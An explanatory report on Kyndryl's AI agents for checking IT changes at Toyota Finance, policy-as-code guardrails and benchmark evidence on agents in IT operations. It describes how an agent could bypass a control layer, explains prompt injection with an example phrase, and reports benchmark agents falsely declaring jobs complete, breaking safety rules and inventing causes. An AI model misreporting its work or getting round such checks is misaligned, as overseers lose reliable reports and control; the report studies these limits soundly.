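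An agent might have prevented the plant stoppage if the maintenance instructions gave the temporary space required. It could have compared that figure with the free space on both sets of servers. Toyota didn't say in its statement whether anyone had written the figure down. If nobody had, a rehearsal on a test copy of the same size would have been a better safeguard. This was evidently possible, because Toyota reproduced the failure afterwards to check its countermeasures.

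### A worked example

In this invented example, the lender from the dependency map above plans to rebuild its 800 GB customer database between 01:00 and 04:00 on a Sunday. The rebuild writes a complete new copy before deleting the old one, so it needs 800 GB of temporary space. The main server has 700 GB free. So does the standby server, which has an identical disk and repeats every operation on the main one. A billing job starts at 03:00.

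Each document looks fine by itself. The problems appear only when someone compares them:

| Problem | Documents that reveal it | What the agent should report |
|---|---|---|
| Too little disk space | The runbook gives the rule for temporary space, and the monitoring data gives the database's size and the free space | The rebuild needs 800 GB and the server has 700 GB, so it is at least 100 GB short |
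| The standby would fail too | The server inventory lists its disk, and the design document explains that it repeats the main server's work | Switching to the standby won't help, and both servers need more space |
| Clash with billing | The change request gives the window, the schedule gives the job's start time, and the dependency map links the job to the database | Billing would start an hour before the window closes, so one of them has to move |

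The agent should first report that the rebuild can't go ahead as planned. It should then quote the relevant line from each document and give the date of each measurement, since 700 GB of free space on Wednesday could be 680 GB by Sunday. It should also identify any missing information. If the schedule doesn't show how long billing takes, the agent can't determine whether 04:00 would be a safe new start time for the rebuild.

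The agent should recommend adding more than 100 GB to each server, because adding only 100 GB would leave no margin. Finishing before billing starts would also be difficult. Rebuilding 800 GB in three hours requires averaging about 74 MB a second, and in two hours about 111 MB a second. Records of earlier rebuilds would show whether the servers could manage that. If not, the engineer could start at midnight or ask the billing team to move its job.

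Very little of this needs a language model. Once the numbers are in a table, a short script can compare 800 with 700 and 03:00 with 04:00 more reliably than a language model can. The model is useful for finding the rule about temporary space in a long runbook, recognising that it applies to this rebuild and passing the right figures to the script.

With only the materials that Dina lists, Toyota Finance's agents might catch the billing clash in a case like this if a rule or runbook linked the job to the database. They would miss the disk shortage, because rules, runbooks and schedules don't show how much space is currently free. To catch it, they would also need access to live monitoring data, which the companies haven't mentioned.

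## How does Kyndryl limit what its agents can do?

Kyndryl's main safeguard is a separate program between the language model and the tools it uses. The model can propose any action, but the program lets through only those the customer's rules allow. This should work well against an agent that tries to run a forbidden command. It helps much less when an agent only gives advice, because a false sentence in a report doesn't usually break a rule.

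### How the framework and Kyndryl Bridge fit together

Kyndryl Bridge could supply the monitoring data that an agent needs to spot a shortage of disk space. According to Cooper, the platform standardises information about automations, incidents and system health so that staff and agents see the same information. This is useful because monitoring tools may describe the same condition differently. For example, one tool may report that a 500 GB disk is 80% full and another that it has 100 GB free.

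However, the agent's report and the engineer's screen both rely on Bridge, so if Bridge holds an outdated reading, both will be wrong and the engineer may take their agreement as confirmation.

The Agentic AI Framework builds and coordinates the agents. Kyndryl (2025) described the framework's core that October. An ingestion tool extracts information from the customer's code and policies, works out how the customer's data depend on each other, and adds what Bridge has collected. Kyndryl's experts help decide which roles agents will take and which people will keep. An "agent builder" then draws on a catalogue of existing agents and workflows to help staff design, test and deploy new ones.

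The language model probably comes from another company. AWS lists KAF, which is probably Kyndryl's framework, as a coordinating layer on Amazon Bedrock, a service that offers several companies' models. If so, Kyndryl controls what surrounds the model, but not how its developer trained it.

Here is how the parts might work together on the Sunday-night database rebuild, and how much of this the companies have confirmed for Toyota Finance:

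| Stage | What would happen | Status at Toyota Finance |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | Bridge reports that the server has 700 GB free | Unconfirmed |
| Reading documents | The ingestion tool extracts the company's rules, runbooks and schedules | The agents will use these materials, but nobody has confirmed which tool will read them |
| Assigning work | The framework gives the plan to an agent for impact analysis | The framework and this type of work are confirmed, but not the number of agents or their roles |
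| Enforcing rules | A separate program checks each action the agent proposes | Unconfirmed, part of Kyndryl's general offering |
| Showing people the work | A dashboard displays the agent's actions and any requests that need a decision | Unconfirmed, part of Kyndryl's general offering |

Dina confirms only one of these parts, the framework. Kyndryl calls policy as code a critical element of the framework, so Toyota Finance may well get the policy controls too. But Kyndryl also stresses that it tailors its products to each customer, and a customer whose agents only read documents might need few of the controls.

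### From "self-learning" agents to policy checks

When Kyndryl (2025) launched the framework that July, it emphasised independence, saying that the framework "self-organizes" and that its agents learn and adapt. SiliconANGLE's *Kyndryl’s new Agentic AI Framework aims to help enterprises knuckle down* (2025) described the agents as "autonomous and self-learning", with human supervisors kept up to date on their work. This independence might alarm a manager responsible for a lender's live database more than it appeals to them.

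Kyndryl said more about controlling agents over the following months. In October, it mentioned "guardian concepts", a vague phrase that suggests some kind of protective check on the agents. In November, Kyndryl (2025) announced Agentic AI Digital Trust, a set of services for managing and securing large numbers of agents. Kyndryl describes a central control point that keeps track of a customer's agents, tests each one before launch and applies guardrails while it runs. The services are meant partly to deal with "shadow AI", AI that employees use without the IT department's knowledge.

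Companies do seem to need such a register. Dina cites a survey of 685 chief information officers in which 81% lacked full oversight of agents built outside formal channels. Two thirds had more than 50 agents in production, and nearly half had retired more than 20 during the year. The survey came from Dataiku, which sells AI software and so also benefits from these worries.

Kyndryl then introduced policy as code in February 2026. In April, it added an assessment that compares a customer's policies, controls and workflows with standards including ISO 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. Such a standard deals with a company's management processes, so a company could meet it and still have an agent that is bad at impact analysis. In June, Kyndryl introduced AI Orchestration for Business, which クラウド Watch reports is meant to extend AI across whole companies.

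The ServiceNow partnership of 9 November introduced Kyndryl Autonomous Operations. Many IT departments use ServiceNow's software to record and approve changes. A few days earlier, Kyndryl's chief executive had told analysts that a joint product would combine AI-powered workflows with Bridge's data and Kyndryl's agents, Kovar reported. The combination could help with change management, because ServiceNow would record whether a manager had approved a change and Bridge would track whether the server was healthy. But the product was introduced almost four weeks after the Toyota Finance announcement, and neither Toyota company is known to have adopted it.

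Kyndryl first marketed autonomy, then control, and then both together as "trusted" autonomy. We can't tell how much the software changed as the marketing did. Some of the product names also overlap. Kyndryl embeds Digital Trust in the framework and also sells it separately, so a new announcement doesn't necessarily mean a new program.

### Policy as code, step by step

The idea of checking requests against written rules is much older than language models. Computer security specialists have long separated the program that makes the decision, called a policy decision point, from the one that carries it out, called a policy enforcement point. Patrick Gormley, who leads Kyndryl's data science and AI consulting, uses the same terms in Kyndryl's *How AI sees more clearly with policy as code* (2026). For an AI agent, the process goes like this:

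1. Someone translates a written rule into a form that software can check.
2. The agent proposes an action, such as starting a database rebuild.
3. The decision point compares the proposal with the rule.
4. The enforcement point allows the action, refuses it or sends it to a person.
5. The system logs the proposal and the decision.

Suppose a lender's written rule is that any change to a live system needs an approved ticket (a numbered change request), must take place within an agreed time window and must have a tested way back. An engineer might translate it into this invented pseudocode:

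```
when an agent asks to start a change:
    read the ticket, the time window and the rollback test result
        from the company's change records

    if any of these records is missing or unreadable:
        send the request to the change manager
    else if the ticket is approved
         and the time now is inside the window
         and the rollback test passed:
        allow the change
    else:
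        refuse the change

    log the request, the records, the decision and the time
```

With a window from 01:00 to 04:00, the program would treat four requests as follows:

| Request | Decision |
|---|---|
| At 01:05, with an approved ticket and a passed rollback test | Allow |
| At 00:50, with the same records | Refuse, because the window hasn't opened |
| At 01:05, with a ticket that still awaits approval | Refuse |
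| At 01:05, with no record of a rollback test | Send to the change manager |

An engineer could instead tell the agent in its instructions never to work outside the window. The agent would usually comply, but it might misinterpret the instruction or lose track of it during a long task. A separate program can enforce the rule even when the model doesn't follow it. Kyndryl's *Policy as Code* therefore describes an enforceable control layer between the model and its tools.

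Such a layer works only if the agent has no other way to reach the live system and the program reads the company's records directly. An agent that also holds an administrator's password for the database can bypass the check completely. If the program relies on the agent's report that the rollback test passed, the check is no more reliable than the agent's own judgement.

Translating the rules into code may be the hardest part. Kyndryl says it extracts them from documents, procedures and existing workflows, but it doesn't explain how much of this work a language model does or who approves the result. Some rules are easy to translate, such as "No database work while the repayment job runs", but a rule like "Changes must be adequately tested" requires someone to decide first what counts as adequate. Deciding that can be useful in itself, since managers who have followed the rule for years may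 discover that they disagree about it.

Gormley says an agent can't see or act on anything outside the code, so it can't act when no rule applies. This is safer for live systems, but an agent facing an unfamiliar emergency may be unable to do anything useful until a person steps in. He also says that if something is in the code, the agent "must execute". Taken literally, that would turn every permission into an order, so he presumably means that agents must follow the rules.

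### Is the execution "deterministic"?

A process is deterministic if the same starting conditions always produce the same result. The pseudocode above is deterministic because the same records and the same time always lead to the same decision. Language models often aren't deterministic in practice, and may give different answers to the same question.

In February, Kyndryl listed "deterministic execution" among the features of policy as code, and said this meant that agents carry out only the actions that predefined policies permit. An agent can stay within this limit and still be unpredictable.

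If an agent takes five steps and the rules permit three actions at each, it has 243 permitted routes through the task (3⁵). Given the same information, it might postpone the billing job one night to make room for the database rebuild, and postpone the rebuild on another night. The program will approve both choices if the rules allow them.

Cooper, Kyndryl's head of delivery, acknowledged in May that agentic systems can behave in "non‑deterministic ways", and that ordinary monitoring therefore isn't enough. This is consistent with the February release if "deterministic" there refers only to the policy check. Gormley's claim that policy as code can keep agents predictable even as their language models change has to be read the same way, because a new model would face the same limits as the old one but could make quite different choices within them.

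A customer could get closer to full predictability by permitting only one action at each step, but the agent would then be little more than a fixed script, and Kyndryl already runs thousands of those. Looser rules let the language model do more useful work but also make more mistakes. Even with policy as code, the customer still has to choose a point between these extremes, and Kyndryl can help with that choice.

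### Mistakes that break no rule

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement produced by a language model. Kyndryl's claims about hallucinations vary in strength. The introduction to Gormley's interview says that enterprise AI "can be engineered to operate without hallucinations". The February release makes the narrower claim that guardrails eliminate their *operational impact*, so a model might still produce false statements, but without affecting operations. Elsewhere, the same release mentions only reducing unexpected behaviour, which is much easier to defend.

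ITPro's *Kyndryl wants to help enterprises keep AI agents in line* repeated the claim about operational impact in its list of features. The wording closely follows Kyndryl's release, so it adds no independent evidence.

The claim holds for some mistakes. If an agent invents a ticket number and asks to start the rebuild, the program won't find the ticket, so the rebuild won't start. If the agent tries to delete an archive that no rule lets it touch, the program will block the deletion. The model has hallucinated in both cases, but the live system is unharmed, which is a real benefit when an agent has the power to change things.

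The program allows the rebuild because the agent has an approved ticket, the time is 01:05 and the rollback test passed. But the server is still 100 GB short of temporary space, so the rebuild fails halfway through. No rule covered disk space. The lender could add one the next day, but such rules protect only against mistakes that somebody has already made or imagined. Toyota's plants stopped in 2023 after regular maintenance, which is the kind of work that a rule would normally permit.

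Even a rule that covers the right subject can contain an error, as the pseudocode above does. If the agent asks to start the three-hour rebuild at 03:50, the program will allow it because 03:50 is inside the window, but the rebuild will run until 06:50, almost three hours after the window closes. The written rule requires the work to *take place* within the window, but the translation checks only when it starts. The program will apply the mistranslated rule to every change until someone notices, whereas a person who misreads a rule may get it right next time.

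False advice is the hardest case for a policy check. Suppose an agent reads the job schedule, overlooks the billing job at 03:00 and reports that the rebuild affects no scheduled jobs. The program would not block this report, because the rules allow the agent to read the schedule and write reports.

The error can then pass through the safeguard. An engineer reads the report and believes it, and the change manager approves the ticket. When the rebuild is due to start, the program finds an approved ticket and allows the change. The program has enforced its rule correctly, but the approval was based on the agent's mistake. This would happen even if a person started the rebuild and the agent had no access to the live system.

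So Kyndryl's claim about operational impact is too strong, especially for agents like those at Toyota Finance, whose only reported output is warnings. An agent that fails to warn can have a large effect on operations without ever taking a forbidden action.

### What does Kyndryl offer against these mistakes?

In addition to blocked actions, Kyndryl's documents describe testable policies, logs, escalation (passing a decision to a person) and human supervision. Each could catch some of the mistakes above.

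Policies in code are easier to test than policies in a handbook. The lender could run last year's change requests through the new rule and review every decision that differed from its managers'. It could also test unusual cases, such as a start ten minutes before the window closes, which would reveal the fault in the pseudocode. Kyndryl also offers a "digital twin", a computer model of the workflow in which customers can run simulations. Its usefulness depends on how complete it is, since a link missing from the dependency map could also be missing from the simulation.

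Digital Trust tests each agent for security, resilience and compliance with policy before launch. An agent could pass all of these tests and still miss half the clashes in a schedule. To check for this, the customer would need to give the agent old change plans with known problems and count how many it found.

Logs would help catch some false advice, for example by showing that the agent reported no clashes without opening Sunday's schedule. The lender could even set a rule that withholds any all-clear report until the agent has looked up every affected system for the whole time window. That would catch an agent that skipped a lookup, but not one that opened the right schedule and misread it.

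Kyndryl also promises that every decision will be explainable. The policy check is easy to explain because the log can record which rule allowed an action, but the agent's own reasoning is harder. If an engineer asks why the agent considered the rebuild safe, the language model can write a plausible answer that doesn't match how it reached its conclusion.

Escalation works when something visible triggers it, such as a missing record. An agent that has overlooked the billing job has no reason to escalate. The lender could avoid this by choosing triggers that don't depend on the agent's confidence. For example, it could send every change to the customer database to a specialist. That would be safer, but would save the specialists less time.

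Kyndryl's most general limit on its agents is human supervision. Gormley insists that people supervise the system and "don't just observe and report". When Kyndryl launched its assessment service in April, its head of strategy, Kris Lovejoy, said that agents could act alone "where appropriate" while people remained accountable. But a dashboard would show that the agent opened the schedule and then wrote that there were no clashes, whether or not that report was correct. The supervisor would need another way to notice the error.

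Kyndryl's work for a manufacturer gives a better idea of what supervision might involve. Tamura describes agents that support impact analysis, which used to depend on experienced engineers who could draw on configuration data, operating procedures and past cases. Kyndryl first identified which decisions AI could support and where human judgement had to remain central. Experienced staff who reviewed the output sometimes found the agent's suggestion better than their own. Tamura says decisions became measurably faster and better, but gives no figures.

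One member of the team said that documented knowledge alone was not enough, and that the AI also needed business context and operational knowledge. Policy as code has the same weakness, because it translates a company's documents and can't add what they leave out.

### How strong is the evidence?

Kyndryl's February release includes no results from tests of how many errors its guardrails stop. One of its two main figures is that 31% of customers see regulatory or compliance concerns as a main barrier to expanding their recent technology investments, which shows demand for a solution. The other is that Kyndryl manages nearly 190 million automations a month. This is relevant experience of running important systems, but running fixed-rule automations safely doesn't show that Kyndryl can restrain a language model that chooses its own steps.

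Cooper says Kyndryl deployed agents in live operations at an international airport for more than 50 uses, and he reports better service quality and fewer Wi-Fi incidents. He doesn't say how many fewer, or whether the policy checks contributed to these results. With fewer restrictions, the airport might have had the same results, or it might have had a serious accident.

Deloitte proposes a similar design, an "Agent Action Enforcement Layer" that would check an agent's planned actions before it carries them out. The layer would examine the sequence of steps, how they depend on each other, which systems they will affect, what data they involve, how sensitive that data is and where it will go. As a consultancy, Deloitte also has a commercial interest in agent governance, and its proposal doesn't show that the design works in practice.

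Still, the proposal identifies a problem that checking actions one at a time can miss. Suppose the rules allow an agent to take a standby server offline for maintenance and to restart the main server. Each action is safe by itself, but doing both at once stops the service. A program that checked the whole plan could catch this if it knew the servers depended on each other. Kyndryl says that it checks every request and that its policies cover a workflow from initial data retrieval to final approval, so it may also check sequences of actions, but its description doesn't make this clear.

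Deloitte's approach would be no better at catching the false report about billing, because there would be nothing wrong with the agent's plan to read the schedule and write a report.

In the Dataiku survey, 72% of chief information officers couldn't consistently confirm that their agents delivered what they were supposed to. A complete log of permitted actions wouldn't be enough to confirm this, because an agent can follow every rule and still do its job badly. The available evidence therefore supports policy checks as a sound way to limit what agents can do, but it gives no reason to expect that they make an agent's conclusions more accurate.

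### Which limits would suit Toyota Finance?

If Toyota Finance's agents only advise, the simplest limit would be an account that can read documents but can't change anything. Operating systems and databases have offered such accounts for decades. Such an account blocks changes whatever the model proposes, as long as nobody gives the agent another way to make them.

Policy as code could add finer limits on what the agents read and where they send it. An agent checking a database update needs to know when the repayment job runs, but not any customer's balance. A rule could also stop it from copying internal documents to an outside service. Cooper lists protection against prompt injection as another necessary control. Prompt injection means planting text that a model mistakes for an instruction, such as "ignore the schedule" in a change request. If the agent followed that instruction, a policy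 check could block forbidden actions, but the agent might still leave a warning out of its report.

Machine-readable rules could be even more useful for checking the change plans. The pseudocode would work just as well if a human engineer made the request. If Toyota Finance had translated its rule against database work during the repayment job into code, a program could check every plan against it and get the same answer each time. Kyndryl markets policy as code mainly as a way to restrain agents in compliance work. With agents that only give advice, it may be more useful for moving some of their tasks to ordinary software that does them better.

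## How well do AI agents perform IT operations tasks?

The work announced for Toyota Finance is checking planned changes, which researchers have studied much less than how well AI agents diagnose and repair faults. In a demanding recent test, the best agent repaired about two thirds of the faults. Most of the evidence on checking comes from language models used in fixed procedures and from simpler prediction software. Both can catch many harmful changes or conflicting rules, but the number of false alarms varies greatly with how engineers set them up.

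### Diagnosing and repairing faults

*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) describes three benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) from 2025 that later tests have tried to improve on. AIOpsLab had 48 tasks in which agents had to detect, diagnose or repair faults in test applications, and a repair counted if every service was running afterwards. ITBench had 42 similar scenarios, and a repair counted once the alert cleared. These standards for repair were lenient, since an alert can clear while the damage remains. In OpenRCA, agents had to identify the causes of 335 recorded failures but had nothing to repair.

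Agents now do fairly well on tests that present one fault at a time. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best results on *SREGym* (2026), which has 90 tasks, were 72.6% for diagnosis and 78.5% for repair.

Fu and colleagues set a stricter test, with 20 tasks on three business applications: a workplace chat service modelled on Slack, an online shop and a program for managing company resources. All three ran on Kubernetes, software that runs applications across groups of machines. The agent had an hour to find and repair the planted faults. A repair counted only if the service handled continuing traffic, the fix lasted through a restart or a repeat of the fault's trigger, and the agent changed nothing outside its permitted scope.

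Ten models from five companies made 3,000 attempts, of which about 35% passed. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best, with a 64.3% pass rate at its most successful setting. Moving models from the lowest reasoning setting to the highest raised the pass rate by only 4.6 percentage points, which could be chance, and more than doubled the cost.

Agents took every action in the reference solution in 1,638 attempts, but 41% of those attempts still failed. In about half of these failures, the agent stopped before the system had recovered, for example while a backlog was still queued. In most of the others, the agent broke a safety rule. In 145 cases, it moved a maintenance window to another unsafe time, a mistake that change checkers are meant to prevent. On tasks with several faults, agents that had made only part of the repair declared the job complete in 549 of 595 cases.

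Tian and colleagues tested agents under much heavier pressure, injecting about 60 overlapping faults in an hour into each of three applications with 11 to 41 services. Each method earned credit for linking alerts to a fault, locating the cause and repairing the fault. The best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100, and none repaired more than 2.4% of the faults while they were active. A runbook of fixed rules with no language model came second. The top method also used rules to group the alerts, but used a language model for diagnosis and planning.

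These scores probably understate what agents can do on an ordinary night. Tian and colleagues deliberately chose an unrealistic load and used two cheaper models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. One agent scored 38.9 instead of 25.4 when there were only five faults, though other conditions also differed.

Few of these tests show how well people would do the same tasks. An exception is DBA-Bench, a set of 106 database tasks. Fu and colleagues report that human administrators safely repaired 93.4% of its scenarios, while the best automated method safely repaired 17.9%.

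Agents can also name a cause without good grounds. Fu and colleagues found that the weakest model on ORCA-bench, which includes 195 cases with no fault, invented an implausible cause in 40% of its reports. This matters for checking changes too, because most plans are harmless and a useful checker must be able to report finding nothing wrong.

Fu and colleagues compare their benchmark with 12 others. None of the 12 lists reviewing a planned change among its types of task.

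### Predicting which changes will cause incidents

The best evidence on planned changes comes from companies that used their own past records to check whether software could have picked out the changes that later caused incidents.

Two of the studies come from banks and concern IT change requests like those at Toyota Finance. *SENTRY* (Arulpragasam, Henrysson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Royal Bank of Canada. *Learning from Change* (Kapel, Lennartz and colleagues, 2026) analyses 175,000 change tickets at the Dutch bank ING. The other two studies concern changes to program code. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (Kurup, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) comes from work with Prime Video, Amazon's streaming service, and *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes using LLM-Based Prediction* (Liu, Jabre and colleagues, 2026) comes from work at Meta.

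| Company | What flagged the changes | Harmful changes caught | Flags that were right | Harmful changes among those tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Royal Bank of Canada | Questionnaire | 20% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Royal Bank of Canada | Decision trees | 63% | 55% | 17% |
| ING | Existing rules | Unclear | 4% | About 2.4% |
| ING | Decision trees | Unclear | 2% to 5% | About 2.4% |
| Prime Video | Claude Sonnet 4.5, shown six examples | 78% | 16% | 5% |
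| Prime Video | Decision trees | 79% | 93% | 5% |
| Meta | Language model trained on past changes, flagging the riskiest 10% | Over 40% | About 1% | About 0.2% |

The decision trees are statistical models trained on past changes to identify which features tend to precede an incident. They aren't language models, and none of the systems in the table is an agent that chooses its own steps.

At Royal Bank of Canada, staff who requested a change to an IT system filled in a questionnaire about the risks, and people who knew the scoring could make a change look safe. A new system rates the risk using 28 features, including how many other systems depend on the one being changed. For one feature, it finds the 100 past requests with the most similar text and gives a higher score if they caused many serious incidents. In a test on 203 changes, it flagged 22 of the 35 harmful ones and 18 of the 168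 others.

The 55% in the table overstates how well this system would do in daily use, because the test contained an unusually large share of harmful changes. Suppose 1.6% of changes were harmful, the share that led to incidents in the FCA's British sample. Out of 1,000 changes, the system would catch about 10 of the 16 harmful ones. It would also flag about 105 of the 984 harmless ones, so only about 9% of its flags would be right. The real figure might be somewhat higher, since some of the "harmless" changes in the test had caused minor incidents and may have looked riskier than most.

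ING's results reflect daily conditions more closely, and they are poor. About 2.4% of randomly picked changes would be harmful, so a system whose picks are right 5% of the time is only about twice as good as chance. Kapel and colleagues report a "weighted recall" of up to 0.93, but their formula gives the share of all changes that the model classified correctly, not the share of harmful changes it caught. If every change counts equally, a model that never flagged anything would score almost 0.98.

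A fairer comparison is how often a model scores a randomly chosen harmful change higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing would do this 50% of the time. Royal Bank of Canada's system did it 87% of the time, the best of ING's models 71% and ING's existing rules 55%. Kapel and colleagues suggest using their scores to rank changes for closer review, which seems more sensible than treating every flagged change as harmful.

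Prime Video's study has the clearest comparison between a language model and simpler software. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, would have caught about 116 of the 149 risky changes but would also have flagged more than 600 safe ones. The decision trees caught about as many risky changes and raised only about nine false alarms.

An older version of Claude read each change and measured features such as the complexity of the code, and the decision trees then used these to judge the risk. Kurup and colleagues found that this worked much better than letting Claude judge the risk itself. Their figures may be too good, though, because they mixed older and newer changes in training and testing, so the trees could learn from changes made after the ones they had to judge. A trial during live events was still only planned.

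Training a language model on a company's own history can help a lot. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024), an earlier Meta study, measured how many severe incidents were caught by holding back the riskiest 10% of code changes. A simple statistical formula caught 27.9%. Two language models without special training on risk caught only about 18% and 23%, but after training on past changes they caught about 36% and 42%.

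Toyota Finance's agents might not have records of past incidents to learn from. The reported materials are rules, runbooks and schedules. Even a large bank may have few useful examples. Royal Bank of Canada had only about 183 harmful changes to learn from in more than five years.

False alarms remain common even at Meta. About 20 in 10,000 code changes there cause an outage. Flagging the riskiest 1,000 would catch at least eight of those 20, compared with two for a random selection, but around 99% of the flags would be false alarms. Liu and colleagues therefore tried to make each flag quicker to check by highlighting the parts of a change that had most influenced the model. Reviewers had to read only about 26% of the changed lines, and in 54% of cases the highlights covered the lines that caused the outage.

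Meta also uses its risk scores to let safe changes through. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that an automated system has reviewed more than 535,000 code changes and put more than 331,000 into use. The reviewed changes caused production incidents at one fiftieth of the rate of other changes. The system accepts only lower-risk changes, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. Still, the results show that a company can clear many routine changes automatically without an obvious rise in incidents.

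Neither bank lets a language model score the changes. Arulpragasam and colleagues rejected the idea because the same request could get a different score an hour later and nobody could trace the reasoning. They argue that an auditor couldn't accept that. The objection is weaker for an agent that reports a specific conflict and quotes the two passages, since an engineer can read them and decide whether the agent is right.

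### Finding contradictions between documents

The closest match to the announced work is *CLASH*, which tests whether language models can find rules that contradict each other. Sami, Tang and colleagues (2026) planted 100 contradictions in 100 personnel documents from a local government, for example by changing a deadline or giving a different official the final decision on a request.

The documents contained about 1,750 clauses, which make more than 1.5 million pairs, so the researchers split the work into steps. Search software picked out the pairs most likely to conflict, and a small language model discarded the obvious mismatches. A stronger model then read each remaining pair, along with the five clauses before and after each clause.

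GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, found 76 of the 100 contradictions this way and raised five false alarms. When given only the two clauses, it found 81 but raised 29 false alarms. The surrounding text reduced false alarms because an exception often comes right after the rule. Similarly, a runbook might forbid restarting a server during the day, then two lines later allow it in an emergency.

Simply giving a model a whole document and asking it to find contradictions worked badly. Two other models tested this way found more than 90% of the contradictions within single documents, but fewer than 14% of the contradictions they reported were real.

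In the local government's files, the tested models found 82% to 94% of contradictions within one document but only 55% to 59% of those between two documents. This is a serious weakness for Toyota Finance, because a change plan, a runbook and a schedule are normally separate documents.

Giving the model more freedom didn't help either. When Sami and colleagues let an agent search the documents itself, the overall score fell from 0.84 to 0.69. They suggest that the extra material let the agent explain away real conflicts. But the evidence in this test fitted into a single prompt. An agent that checks a database update has to consult other systems, so it may need some freedom to search.

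Planted contradictions may be easier to find than real ones. When the researchers ran the same method on unaltered documents, it found three contradictions in a university's policies and two in the US Defense Department's personnel rules, but nobody knows how many it missed. In one case, two university policies required different forms for the same discrimination report.

Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, tried to limit false alarms when using a language model to find inconsistencies among 405 rules in OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. For each inconsistency it reported, the language model had to describe a situation in which both rules applied, explain why no response could satisfy both, and show that the surrounding text didn't settle the matter. This method produced 13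 reports, five of them valid, at about $11 per valid report. None of the five other methods they tried produced as many valid reports or as high a share of valid ones.

The same requirement would be useful for an agent that checks IT changes. Before warning that a database update breaks a rule, the agent would have to give the date and hour of the conflict and quote the documents that describe the update and the rule. Even with this requirement, most of the reports in this test were wrong.

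### Checking configurations and tracing impact

*Configuration Validation with Large Language Models* (2023) introduced Ciri, a tool that uses a language model to check configuration files. Ciri gives the model a file with a few worked examples and prompts it to list any errors and the reasons for them.

More recent work has also tested whether models can repair the errors. *Kubernetes Misconfigurations in the Wild* (2026) gave language models faulty configuration files, either alone or with a description of the error. A repair counted as correct if the file had a valid format and checking tools no longer reported problems with it. A file could meet both conditions and still give a lender's database too little disk space.

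A model also had trouble with context in *Towards Secure Cloud-Native Computing* (2026), where it was inconsistent on types of file whose safety depends on how the rest of the system uses them. Infrastructure design poses the same difficulty, because the right setting for one server often depends on the other servers.

Combining a model with ordinary checking software looks more promising. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) describes a study at the Chinese technology company Tencent, in which software scanned program code for faults and language models judged only whether each warning made sense. The best combinations removed 94% to 98% of the false alarms while keeping most of the warnings about real faults.

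Impact analysis has the least evidence of the three areas announced for Toyota Finance. In *DRILS*, Ramesh and Peranandam (2026) use several cooperating agents to work out what a change affects. *LLM-Driven Cost-Effective Requirements Change Impact Analysis* (2025) describes another method for doing this. Both methods trace effects between written product requirements, not between servers and scheduled jobs. No comparable test on live infrastructure seems to be public.

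### Why one score isn't enough

An agent that checks a change has to get several steps right in a row. For a database update, it might have to find the right runbook, identify the affected systems, read their schedule, compare the times and write an accurate warning. If each of these five steps succeeds 90% of the time and the steps are independent, all five succeed only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Debnath applied the same arithmetic to failed prototypes.

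Real steps are rarely independent, so the true success rate for a whole task can be higher or lower than the product of the step success rates. Suppose one plan in ten is so confusing that the agent gets every step wrong, while it handles the other nine perfectly. Then the success rate is 90% both for each step and for the whole task.

An agent might instead run short of time on half of its tasks and get one step wrong in each of those, with the mistakes spread evenly over the five steps. Each step would still succeed 90% of the time, but the whole task would succeed only 50% of the time. These two cases give the highest and lowest task success rates possible when each of five steps succeeds 90% of the time.

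The 90% can be misleading because researchers may have measured each step with correct information from the step before. An agent working from its own mistake could do worse, although rechecking its work could help it do better. Researchers have to run whole tasks, several times each, to find out how well an agent does.

*InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of agent and model on 12 tasks, which included recovering crashed machines and setting up storage. Each combination attempted every task three times. The highest average score was 89.2%, with partial credit for incomplete work, but the strongest combination completed only 28 of its 36 attempts (77.8%) perfectly.

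Even an average over repeated attempts can hide how predictably an agent fails. Suppose two agents try three tasks three times each, and both succeed in six of their nine attempts. One always solves the same two tasks and never the third, so its owner can avoid giving it that kind of work. The other solves each task two times out of three, so its owner can't predict which attempt will fail.

A simple way to run this test on a change checker is to submit the same plan ten times. If the agent warns about the repayment job in only seven runs, an engineer who runs it once has a 30% chance of getting no warning. Running it three times would cut that chance to about 3% if the misses were random. But if the agent missed the job because its schedule was outdated, it would miss the job on every run.

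Scores also depend on what the researchers check, so a supplier could truthfully advertise a high score on one kind of check to a customer who cares more about another. In Gao and colleagues' study, agents passed 91.5% of the checks on whether the system worked, 80.9% on whether the repair lasted and only 38.9% on whether they had cleaned up afterwards.

### Kyndryl's own evidence

Kyndryl's most prominent example is an international airport where Cooper reports more than 50 uses of agents, more reliable flight information displays and "fewer Wi-Fi incidents". He gives no baseline, so we can't tell how large the improvements were. He also doesn't compare the airport with a similar one, or with a part of it that had no agents, so other changes, such as new Wi-Fi equipment, might explain the results. The number of uses shows how widely Kyndryl deployed its agents, not how well they worked.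 Cooper doesn't list the uses, so we also can't tell whether any of them involved checking changes before they went ahead.

Kyndryl's pilot with a Japanese manufacturer is better evidence because it at least compares a wait of about a month with one of about a week. But that comparison measures only speed, not whether the designs were correct. Kyndryl hasn't published the share of problems its agents caught or the share of their warnings that were right for either customer.

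### What carries over to Toyota Finance?

If Toyota Finance's agents only advise, their ability to repair systems matters less than it does in the benchmarks. The mistakes in those tests are still relevant, because an agent that fixes one of two faults and declares the job complete could also find one clash in a change plan and miss another.

When only one or two changes in a hundred cause an incident, even a good risk score produces mostly false alarms, and this would be true of any model Toyota Finance might use. A checker that looks for specific broken rules could do better, because a plan can break a rule whether or not an incident follows.

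Toyota Finance's task relies on private documents, unlike most benchmarks, which often use public software that models have probably learned about. Fu and colleagues had to block agents from code-sharing sites to stop them looking up answers. Toyota Finance's documents are also presumably in Japanese, whereas Sami and colleagues and Xie and colleagues tested models on English ones.

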